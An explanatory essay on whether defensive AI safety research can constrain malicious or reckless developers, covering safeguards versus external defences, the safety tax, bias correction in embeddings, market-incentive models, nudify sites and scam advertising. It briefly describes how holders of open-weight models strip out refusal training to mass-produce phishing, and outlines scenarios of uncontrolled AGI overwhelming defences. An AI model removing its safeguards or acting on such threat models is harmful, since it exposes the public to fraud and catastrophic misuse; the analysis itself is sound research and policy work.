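# Can defensive AI safety research succeed against developers who have no reason to restrain their systems?

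## What is the argument that defensive safety research must fail?

AI safety is research on preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence. Some researchers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, or study the models' inner workings to find out why they give the answers they do. Others test new systems for dangerous abilities before release, or build tools that detect forged video and malicious software.

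"Defensive safety research" means research that aims to prevent or limit harm from AI systems, whoever builds them. The field has no sharp boundary, and it includes work on both AI safety and AI ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. They found that ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers have mostly studied risks they anticipate from new capabilities. Both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

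Sceptics argue that the people who read and apply safety research are mostly those who already wanted to avoid harm. Someone who builds an AI system to defraud or kill will ignore it, and a company that cares mainly about speed may ignore it too. If their systems also make more money or improve faster than those of careful developers, the research would seem to protect the public only from the developers who posed the least danger.

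We found no single founding text for this argument. Parts of it appear in forum posts, policy papers and formal models of competition, but most of the people who wrote these accept only one or two of the parts, so any complete version is a reconstruction.

### Two chatbots

A furniture shop that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions might start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. The shop could train the model further to refuse to insult people or give out other customers' addresses, then add a filter and a chat window. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "model" for what the shop started from and "system" for the finished chatbot.

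A fraudster downloads the same model, trains the refusals out of it, and uses it to write thousands of messages that seem to come from the shop. Each message tells a customer that a delivery has failed and a small fee is due.

The case is invented, but each step in it is plausible. As Bengio and colleagues explain, people who hold a model's weights can undo its safety training or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

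The shop's refusal training is a self-applied safeguard, a measure that works only if the system's own developer adopts it. It keeps the shop's chatbot polite but has no effect on the fraudster's. A spam filter at the customer's email provider, or a bank that holds a suspicious payment, may stop the fraudster. These are external defences, which protect people from systems that others have built and don't need the fraudster's consent. Patching vulnerable software and screening orders for synthetic DNA are also external defences.

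Refusal training would do little here even if the fraudster had left it in place. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and a co-author, points out that "phishing emails are just regular emails". (Phishing means using deceptive messages to get passwords or other sensitive data.) The malicious part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the model never sees. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. The essay concludes that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. It allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

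Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, draw a similar line along a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, a first harm follows, and then wider damage. They give the name "capability-modifying" to measures that act on development and spread, and "adaptation" to measures that act further down the chain. Their worked example is a criminal who uses AI to write tailored phishing emails to a company's staff:

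- Avoidance makes the attack harder to mount. The company can keep its employees' names and contact details out of reach.
- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff, flag suspicious messages and let very few people open the sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. The company can keep false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them.

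This division does not quite match the one between self-applied safeguards and external defences. For example, a law against developing a dangerous capability is capability-modifying, but it does not depend on the developer's goodwill. Whether the sceptic's argument applies to a measure depends on whose cooperation the measure needs.

The type of developer also matters. A malicious developer builds or adapts a system to do harm, or profits from harm and does not mind it. A reckless developer does not want harm but accepts more risk than others to gain speed or profit. A cautious developer adopts safeguards even when they reduce speed or profit. The fraudster counts as a developer because he altered a model, even though he never trained one from scratch. If he had only typed requests into a chatbot running on a company's own computers, the company's filters would have applied to him, at least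 until he found a way around them. A self-applied safeguard can therefore hamper malicious customers but not a malicious developer.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A safeguard binds only those who adopt it.
2. It costs its adopter something.
3. Harmful systems therefore earn more or advance faster.
4. Developers without scruples can build or obtain systems of comparable power.
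5. Defence cannot make up the difference.

So safety research fails to prevent the harm.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition if "safeguard" means one that developers apply to their own systems, and few people dispute it. Bernardi and colleagues expect that some developers will always release models without safeguards, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. They cite the French company Mistral, which released some model weights without them and said that users could then test and refine moderation themselves. They also expect that even if some countries made safeguards compulsory, more permissive ones would probably remain. But safety research also produces external defences, which premise 1 does not cover, so the premise alone shows only that one part of the field cannot reach malicious developers.

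Researchers call the burden in premise 2 the safety tax, or alignment tax. It is the performance, time or money a developer loses by adopting a safeguard. A company that holds back a model for more testing, for example, may lose customers to a less careful rival. The tax varies between safeguards and can be negative. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) observe in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, has commercial value as well as safety value. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so even a developer that doesn't care about safety has a reason to fix it.

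A fraudster wants an obedient chatbot as much as a shop does, and he can use the research that makes models follow instructions without using the research that makes them refuse. Guest and colleagues advise governments and other public-interest bodies to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse. That seems right if other alignment work will get done anyway.

The weakest step in the argument is the "therefore" in premise 3. A safeguard may cost money, but leaving it out may hurt the developer more, through lost customers, lawsuits or prison. To get from premise 2 to premise 3, the sceptic needs externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. If a system can produce fake intimate images of real people, the psychological and social harm falls on the victims, not the developer. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a typical market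 failure and add that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Where the developer does suffer for the harm, premise 3 may be false. Premise 3 also combines two claims, one of which can be true without the other, since a fraudster may earn very well from a model that is years out of date.

"Comparable power" in premise 4 needs a standard of comparison. The fraudster needs only a model that can write a plausible message about a sofa. Someone who wants to take down a power grid presumably needs a much more capable model, and might have to steal a leading company's model weights to get it. The thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that now push the company to be careful.

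Premise 5 is about the offence-defence balance, which is how much defenders must spend to offset each pound spent on attack. If that amount is *k* pounds and attackers spend *A* pounds, defenders need *kA* pounds. The premise holds where *kA* is more than defenders have or are willing to spend, or where no amount of money would offset the attack. A high *k* alone is not enough to make it true, because defenders are often far richer than attackers.

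The writers who come closest to asserting premise 5 are concerned with AI much more powerful than a fraudster's chatbot. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all mental work. Byrnes thinks that good AGIs would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence and people may not trust the good AGIs enough. In *The second system problem*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight asks whether society could reorganise itself so that no single AI could do too much damage. He thinks this looks harder than protecting cities from nuclear weapons, because the AI would be much cleverer than the people planning against it. He suggests that if the population were split into isolated cells to stop a virus,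 the AI would make a virus that birds carry. He adds that this problem seems "mostly orthogonal to alignment research". Premise 5 could easily be true of engineered viruses but false of phishing, so it needs to be tested separately for each hazard.

### What would count as success

People who disagree about whether safety research must fail often mean different things by success. It can mean at least three things: that no harmful system exists, that harm stays tolerable, or that the risk is lower than it would have been without the research.

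The argument is strongest against the hope that no harmful system will exist. If *N* developers each have an independent chance *r* of producing one, the chance that none does is (1 − *r*)^*N*. With 100 developers and a risk of one per cent each, that is about 37 per cent. With 500 developers it is under one per cent, and research that halved each developer's risk would raise it only to about 8 per cent. The forum post *Unaligned AI is coming regardless* similarly argues that, given enough time, an unaligned AI is bound to appear, perhaps from a prodigy in a basement, even if somebody else has already solved alignment. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the related worry that a solution would leave the world with a growing number of AGIs able to improve themselves, unless someone took drastic action to prevent it. If success requires that no harmful system exists, the sceptic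 needs only premises 1 and 4.

It is a harsh standard. No police force has abolished fraud, and few people conclude that police forces have failed.

Whether harm can stay tolerable is a much more open question. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) claims that detection matters more than prevention and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. If that is right, the defence can succeed even if dangerous systems exist. To deny this, the sceptic needs premise 5 in full. It is also unclear who decides what is tolerable. Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating the decisions developers make before a release about how much risk to accept. A society can live with a steady trickle of fake delivery notices but might not survive one successful pathogen, so for harms of that size, keeping harm tolerable is nearly the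 same as preventing it altogether.

The claim that research lowers risk is the easiest of the three to defend. Let *a* be the chance of a catastrophe from developers who adopt safeguards and *m* the chance of one from developers who do not. If the two are independent, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*). If *a* is 10 per cent and *m* is 5 per cent (both numbers are made up), the total is 14.5 per cent. Research that cuts *a* to 2 per cent and leaves *m* unchanged lowers the total to 6.9 per cent. Risk falls even though malicious developers have adopted nothing, because accidents at careful companies were part of the danger. To cancel the gain, the research would have to raise *m* from 5 to almost 13 per cent. Some critics think that safety research raises the danger from reckless developers by handicapping cautious ones, but that claim is not among the five premises.

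### The saboteur and the competitor

The argument comes in two versions, and people often run them together. One is about malice and the other about competition.

In the competitive version of the argument, nobody wants harm. Two companies race to release a product, though each would rather test it properly. If one gains customers by skipping the tests, the other may skip them too. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers safety because the others do. It may end in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If both companies are skipping tests, one that went back to testing would only lose ground. This version depends mainly on premises 2 and 3. Premise 4 needs little further support, since a reckless company may already own one of the best models in the world.

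The fullest statement of the competitive version is a forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Its summary contains the line "Safety research without regulation is optional", and its four premises are all about cautious and reckless laboratories, not people who want to cause harm. Its proposed remedy is lobbying for rules that bind every laboratory. Such rules could plausibly work on companies that want to avoid fines and would accept having to be careful if their rivals did too.

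A saboteur needs only one system good enough for his planned attack, and does not have to earn more or advance faster than anyone else. In his case the argument therefore needs only premises 1, 4 and 5, and the economics in the middle hardly matter. A subsidy for safety testing would not sway him. Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence lies more in the raw power it would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies than in an AI that escapes control. On this view, even a perfectly obedient system would be catastrophic in the wrong hands.

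Evidence about one version therefore does little to settle the other. Saboteurs would be just as dangerous if competition hardly eroded safety at all, and companies might still race each other into an accident even if saboteurs could never get hold of a powerful model. The fraudster with his chatbot falls between the two cases. He is malicious by the definition above, but he is after money, so if the banks block enough of his payments he may leave the furniture shop's customers alone and look for something more profitable.

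## What does bias correction in word embeddings protect against, and whom?

Software that sorts job applications or ranks search results has to turn words into numbers. One common way is a word embedding, which gives each word a list of numbers called a vector. Word2vec, an early method that is still popular, produces these vectors by training a small neural network to predict a word from the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vector for "bathroom" is close to the one for "bathtub".

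Word vectors reflect how people have used the words, including their prejudices. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a widely used embedding, built from Google News articles, that represents each word as 300 numbers. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". The same arithmetic on "computer programmer" gave "homemaker".

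"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" describes a hypothetical search engine that uses word embeddings to rank computer science students' web pages. If two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, John's will rank higher because the embedding places male names closer to computing terms. This can happen even if nobody at the search company wanted it.

Correcting the bias is almost purely a self-applied safeguard. Only someone who controls the search engine can do it, and Mary will probably never find out whether anyone did.

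### The 2016 method

Bolukbasi and colleagues first looked for a direction in the embedding that corresponds to gender. They took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and calculated the direction that best accounts for the ten differences.

Next they removed that direction from every word that is not gendered by definition, so "nurse" and "programmer" lost their gender component while "sister" and "businessman" kept theirs. Someone has to decide which words count as gendered. The researchers picked 218 by hand from dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449.

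An invented example with two numbers per word shows the effect. Let the first number measure gender, so that the gender direction is (1, 0). Let "programmer" be (0.28, 0.96), "he" (0.8, 0.6) and "she" (−0.8, 0.6). Each vector has length one, so we get the similarity of two words by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results:

- "programmer" and "he": 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.80
- "programmer" and "she": 0.28 × (−0.8) + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.35

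Removing the gender component turns "programmer" into (0, 0.96), and rescaling it to length one gives (0, 1). Its similarity to both "he" and "she" is now 0.60.

The last step, equalising, adjusts pairs of words that differ in more than gender. "He" and "she" mirror each other in the example, but real pairs seldom do. If "she" were (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected "programmer" would have a similarity of 0.8 to "she" and 0.6 to "he", a new bias in the other direction. Equalising gives both words the average of their second numbers, 0.7, and sets their first numbers to about 0.71 and −0.71 to keep their lengths at one. "Programmer" then has a similarity of 0.7 to each.

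To test the method, the researchers had the embedding generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked ten people to judge each one. A majority of the judges saw a gender stereotype in 19 per cent of the analogies before correction and in 6 per cent afterwards. The original embedding gave "nurse" as the female counterpart of "doctor", while the corrected one gave "physician". Scores on three standard tests of quality barely changed; the largest difference was a fall from 54.5 to 54.1.

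### What the correction left behind

Three years later, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argued that the method mostly hid the bias. The two-number example makes correction look more thorough than it is, because removing the gender component leaves only one number, while a real embedding with 300 dimensions keeps 299. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

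"Lipstick on a Pig" reports several tests on the corrected vectors. In one, a program sorted the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters without being told which were which. In another, a classifier trained on 1,000 biased words had to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. A third measured how closely a word's original bias matched the share of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours.

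| Test by Gonen and Goldberg | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Correct guesses by the classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between a word's bias and its neighbours' | 0.741 | 0.686 |

Guessing at random would score about 50 per cent on the first two tests. Male and female first names also still differed in how close they were to words for career and family. A rival method, which confines gender to one part of the vector during training, did little better, because the classifier guessed correctly for 96.53 per cent of its words.

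This matters in hiring because software that ranks CVs can discriminate even without the word "she". It can learn from past decisions to mark down words from one cluster, and those clusters remain after the correction.

Word embeddings are still in use. They are cheaper than large language models, and many chatbots use some kind of embedding to look up documents before they answer. For that reason, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) returned to the 2016 method in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*. They worked at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain. They corrected six public embeddings for gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and social background, one after another, and tested each embedding on 95 analogies before and after.

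After bias correction, the number of biased answers fell from 15 to 14 for gender but rose from 28 to 78 for disability and from 10 to 32 for ethnicity. Many answers also stopped making sense. One corrected embedding returned "uncle" for every question about men and women, and another returned "unemployed" for ten of its 15 questions about rich and poor. A classifier could still recover the original bias of most words, with 92 per cent accuracy for gender in one embedding and above 77 per cent in every case.

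These results understate how well the method works, because Bolukbasi and colleagues designed it to correct for one characteristic at a time, and three of the six embeddings came from models meant to represent words in context, not on their own. In a separate test on whole groups of words, the correction did usually weaken the stereotypes that the test detected. But a firm that wants to treat its customers fairly would want to correct for several characteristics at once, as Dwyer and colleagues did.

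### Newer models

A language model such as the one behind a chatbot computes new internal numbers, called activations, for each text it processes, rather than keeping one fixed vector for each word. The idea of removing a direction still applies to these activations.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide which job candidates to interview. The CVs differed only in details that signalled race or gender, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The instruction worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups. The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

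They then measured the average activations for each group, took the difference as the direction for race or gender, and moved every new activation to the midpoint along that direction. The gaps fell below 2.5 per cent, and usually below 1 per cent. This is probably the best evidence that methods derived from the 2016 one can work, although the researchers measured interview decisions and did not look for leftover traces the way Gonen and Goldberg had.

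The direction of the bias depends on the question, and it may surprise readers who know only the older work. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most models rated women as more qualified and more hirable than men but recommended lower pay for them. Prompt instructions did not fix that either.

Correcting one bias can make a model worse in other respects. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four correction methods to ten models, each time targeting bias about race, gender, religion or profession. They scored the results on a measure that combines freedom from stereotypes with the ability to tell a sensible sentence from an irrelevant one. The score improved significantly in 20.6 per cent of cases for the targeted bias, but worsened significantly in 31.5 per cent of cases for untargeted biases.

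Some of that damage is lost coherence rather than new prejudice, because the score combines the two. The models were also small (one to seven billion parameters), and the test set had only 78 items on religion. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, got a much better result by teaching models techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. At best, the models had an average bias of 2 per cent with 90 per cent accuracy on reasoning tests, and untargeted bias fell by up to 14.8 per cent. So the side effects are common but do not seem inevitable.

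Commercial developers more often rely on general alignment training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. This may teach a model to avoid open prejudice while leaving its hidden bias largely unchanged. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that alignment cut a measure of explicit racial bias from 49.6 to 8.13 per cent. But on a word-association test, the aligned model linked "black" with negative words 91.4 per cent of the time, up from 64.1 per cent before alignment. An unbiased model would do so half the time. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that hidden bias stayed stable in two much smaller Llama models.

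Using a larger model does not reliably reduce bias. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) asked three models of 32 to 70 billion parameters to remove the bias from their own answers, and found that the remaining bias did not fall steadily with model size.

Bias in a general-purpose model may have no complete solution. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that fairness means different things for different groups and uses, and that a model with countless uses cannot satisfy all of them. Its developer also cannot solve the problem by deleting gender or nationality from the training text. If we cut "in Portugal" from a story about a woman who grew up there and found a trip to South America easy, we lose the reason it was easy. Anthis and colleagues think tests for particular uses and standards for developers are more promising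 than a guarantee of fairness.

### Who has to want the correction

When bias correction works, it protects people subject to the decisions of a developer who wants to be fair. They may be job applicants, borrowers or students with web pages, and most have no say in which software the developer uses.

Bias correction does nothing for the people it is meant to protect if the developer does not care. The uncorrected Google News embedding was still available for download when Dwyer and colleagues tested it, nine years after Bolukbasi and colleagues had offered a corrected version and urged people to use it.

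A developer who wants the bias can run the method in reverse to increase it. In the two-number example, he could increase the gender component of "programmer" until its vector was (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity would then be 0.96 to "he" and zero to "she". But he hardly needs this method to discriminate, since he could write a rule that rejects every CV from a women's college.

The sceptic's first premise holds so far, but the argument's three types of developer leave out an important fourth, the developer who has not checked his system for bias. Amazon built a tool to screen CVs and trained it on past applications, most of which had come from men. Dwyer and colleagues report that the company had to scrap the tool in 2018 after it turned out to be biased against women. Nothing in that account suggests that Amazon wanted to reject women. A developer like this is not malicious, nor perhaps especially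 reckless, and he may need only research that identifies where to look.

Other developers need a reason to correct bias. Discrimination law can provide one, as can the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and so can concern for their reputation. When married couples noticed that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, had to defend itself in public. It said that it did not base decisions on gender, but this was a weak defence because a system can pick up gender from other details even when gender is not an input.

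The evidence on adoption is patchy and mostly indirect. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven recent models on nine kinds of bias. They found the strongest stereotypes in areas with few published tests, such as caste and accent, and concluded that developers work on the biases that others measure. We would expect this if reputation drove the work, but biases that attract little research may also be harder to correct.

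Adoption also seems uneven. Both versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 in the study gave stereotyped answers on every kind of task and refused at most 5.6 per cent of prompts. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI security, attribute this to weaker alignment. But the other models differed less from Grok than that explanation suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9 per cent of questions about which group should get a job or resource, and chose the stereotyped option every time it answered.

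Lost performance does not look like the main obstacle. Karvonen and Marks found that their correction lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by less than 0.5 per cent for two model families and by 1 to 3.7 per cent for a third. The FCA study found a worse result in one embedding, where the number of nonsensical answers doubled from 33 to 66 out of 95. Correction can also have a commercial cost. Bolukbasi and colleagues conceded that a stereotype may carry useful statistics in some applications, and an advertiser who predicts clicks might not want to lose them. An employer, however, loses good programmers if the company's software hides them. The size of the safety tax for AI systems in general is a separate question.

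Research on bias also produces tests that do not depend on the developer's goodwill. Anyone who can query a system can send it pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and count how many interviews each name is offered. A regulator, a newspaper or a rejected applicant's lawyer could do this. The test is part of an external defence, although it protects nobody until someone acts on the result. It also works only on systems that outsiders can access, and an employer who runs their own software privately may never allow that.

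### Why this is a poor model of catastrophe

Harm from biased software adds up decision by decision. If 100 employers handle equal numbers of applicants and 90 of them adopt a correction that works, about 90 per cent of the harm disappears. The ten who refuse can mistreat only their own applicants. If 100 developers each had a system that could help someone design a pathogen, ten who refused safeguards might be enough to cause an epidemic that reached everybody.

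Bias in word embeddings also leaves researchers time to fix their mistakes. Researchers published a correction in 2016, others showed in 2019 that much of the bias had survived it, and people are still testing successors. Meanwhile, some applicants lost jobs they should have got. That harm is real, but they could sometimes appeal or sue, and the employer could change the software. Nobody could repair a pandemic in that way, and three years would be too long to wait to learn that a safeguard against one was superficial.

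Malice also matters less here, because someone who wants to discriminate can do almost as much harm with a pile of CVs as with a biased embedding. Most of the harm that research can prevent therefore comes from people who were careless or did not know about the bias. This makes bias correction a reasonable analogy for preventing accidents at companies that would rather avoid them, but a bad one for stopping a saboteur, who may gain a great deal from a powerful model and has no use for a method that makes it fair.

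## Do harmful AI systems earn more than safe ones?

The sceptic's third premise is that harmful AI systems earn more than safe ones. Whether this is true depends on how much of the harm falls on the company that caused it.

Suppose a harmful feature adds *g* to a developer's profit and does harm worth *H*, and the developer expects to bear a share *s* of that harm. Restraint pays when *sH* is greater than *g*, or when *s* is greater than *g*/*H*. If the feature adds £10 million in profit and does £50 million of harm, restraint pays once the developer expects to bear more than a fifth of the harm.

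Lost customers count towards the share of the harm a developer bears, just as fines do. The share a developer expects to bear also depends on the chance of getting caught. A developer who would have to pay for all the harm if anyone proved it, but who thinks there is a one in ten chance of that, expects to bear only a tenth and will keep the feature. If the profit is larger than the harm, the developer could compensate every victim in full and still make money.

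The condition does not apply to a saboteur, who counts the harm as a gain.

### What competing firms would spend on safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much a profit-seeking industry would invest in safety if nobody forced it to. One provider rents a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can make such errors rarer by collecting more examples for safety training.

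The parties move in a fixed order, and each maximises its own profit given what has already happened:

1. The provider enters the market and decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

An agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the total amount of safety training that the provider and the agency give the agency's chatbot. The provider's data counts for less because it fits the agency's business less well. *b* is the cost of the errors that more training could remove, and β determines how fast training removes them. *a* covers all other costs, including those of errors that would remain even after perfect training.

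If *a* is £4, *b* is £1 and β is one half, a sale costs £5 with one unit of training, £4.50 with four, £4.20 with 25 and £4.10 with 100. The first few units save much more than the last few, so an agency stops when another unit would cost more than it saves.

Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. An agency with a more reliable chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Winning those customers adds to its own profit but not to the industry's, because they only move from one agency to another. With five agencies whose services are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), β still at one half, and a provider that does little training of its own, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency has about 76 per cent more safety training than would maximise the joint profit.

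The same formulas imply that more competition can reduce chatbot safety training. Each of five agencies would have about 22 per cent less of it than each of two. With more rivals, each agency sells and earns less, so a saving on every sale is worth less to it. Total safety training can rise again with very many agencies, because the provider can charge all of them for the same training and may do enough for everyone.

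The provider may underinvest in training because it pays for the training before it bargains with each agency separately, and so recovers only part of what the training is worth to its customers. If it captures half of the gain, and doubling the benefit to an agency takes four times as much data, it will collect only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry as a whole. The agencies would gladly pay for more between them, but they can't arrange that through separate bargains.

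A regulator could set a minimum safety standard for the provider's model or for the finished chatbots. In Tsoy's analysis, either standard raises safety or leaves it unchanged, whereas in an earlier model with only one downstream firm, a weak standard could lower safety. A strict standard also cuts profits, so the agencies may decide not to use the language model, or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which would be hard for a real regulator to achieve.

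All this counts against the sceptic, because a lawful business that suffers for its chatbot's mistakes will pay for some safety out of self-interest. However, Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that become rarer as training data grows, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency can learn from complaints how much to spend on avoiding errors, but nobody learns from experience in this way how much to spend on preventing an epidemic.

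The model also assumes that errors harm the agency. If three quarters of the harm fell on outsiders who could neither complain nor sue, *b* would be a quarter as large, and with β at one half the agency would want about 40 per cent as much safety training. If all the harm fell on outsiders, it would want no safety training.

Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers that the firms do not pay for. When an appendix includes this harm, the best level of safety spending can, oddly, fall as well as rise, because a safer chatbot is also cheaper to run, and firms that use it more may cause more accidents in total. This would matter most for errors that training cannot remove.

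### Why the harm often falls on someone else

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why an AI developer may bear only a small share of the harm. A victim who sues has to trace the injury to a particular choice in the system's design, which is difficult when one company trained the model, another built a product on it, a third offered the product to the public and a user typed the request. Much of the evidence about how the developer managed its risks is private. Responsibility is even harder to establish when AI agents act with little human supervision.

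Each of these obstacles lowers *s* without reducing the harm. A developer could therefore cause more harm than before and have less reason to prevent it.

A dominant company might bear more of the harm than a small one. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, suggest that if a few firms control the market, they may take better account of accidents and malicious use. One reason could be that a scandal that puts the public off chatbots hurts a company with most of the market much more than one with 1% of it. Vipra and Korinek expect firms facing stronger competition to release products sooner and spend less on safety research.

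This does not necessarily contradict Tsoy, whose agencies compete over errors that hurt their own business and gain nothing by being first. Competition may have the opposite effect where speed wins the market, a case that models of races cover. Vipra and Korinek also think that concentration has its own safety risks, since a fault in one model can spread through every product that relies on it.

### Selling fake nudes

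"Nudify" tools use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake naked picture. They are a useful test because customers pay for the harm itself, which falls on the women in the pictures rather than on the customers. Safety training could not make a nudify site better for its customers.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that offered such tools. Together, the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. A typical site gives away one to five pictures, then sells credits, or a subscription for about $10 to $20 a month.

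The best available estimate of what AI nudify sites earn is rough. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* reports an analysis of 85 sites by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Indicator put their combined revenue at about $36 million a year, or some $420,000 per site, excluding sales through the messaging app Telegram. Many sites also pay commission to people who send them customers, and one well-known service claims that its partners have earned $2.6 million this way. Graphika repeats the claim in *Don't Look at This Photograph* but could not verify it.

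The harm is probably much larger than the revenue. The Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* cites an estimate by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, that sexual deepfakes have victimised as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries. It also cites a survey in which 6 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said that someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude. Nobody knows how many of these pictures came from the 85 sites. But if the sites were responsible for only a tenth of UNICEF's number, or 120,000 children, then valuing the harm to each child at just $300 would make the total equal to the sites' revenue for a year, without counting any adult victims.

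So *g*/*H* is low, and operators would be better off restraining their systems if they had to bear even a modest share of the harm. They seem to bear very little. Britain has required pornographic sites to check visitors' ages properly since July 2025, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found such checks on only two of the 163 nudify sites that were open to British visitors in April 2026.

The operators of nude-generator sites have to spend money on avoiding the authorities and the banks. Some sites show customers an ordinary card checkout but settle the payment in cryptocurrency. One site with over a million visitors a month recruits people to accept money through their personal accounts, and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. An ordinary business, such as a furniture shop, doesn't have these expenses. We might call them a tax on harm, by analogy with the safety tax,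 but so far they have not been high enough to put the sites out of business. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier.

The figures show that a harmful product can pay for itself, not that harmful AI earns more than safe AI. The combined revenue of all 85 sites would be negligible for a large technology company. For an individual developer, though, the relevant comparison is with whatever else he could sell. Someone with an open-weight image model and no reputation to protect would have to compete with many free photo editors if he sold a legitimate product. He may well earn more from nudes, even if the industry as a whole does not.

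### Advertising for swindlers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a much larger and more respectable company. Its case concerns advertising rather than chatbots, but automated systems determine which advertisements people see and which advertisers are banned. Someone who clicks on a fraudulent advertisement is likely to see more of them, because the software uses clicks to predict interest.

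In November and December 2025, Reuters published findings from internal Meta documents about this business, in articles that appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The company's spokesman called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true number was lower, but declined to give it.

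Meta's staff had made a calculation similar to the one at the start of this section. According to a document from November 2024, the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the higher legal risk. In another document, staff expected fines of up to $1 billion. Even a fine of $1 billion every year would be only a seventh of that revenue. According to the November document, the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators, and the leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. The spokesman denied that this was company policy.

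Showing one more advertisement probably costs Meta very little, so most of the revenue from it may be profit. The calculation, as Reuters describes it, leaves out the victims' losses. Those losses matter to Meta only to the extent that victims, regulators or honest advertisers can make the company pay.

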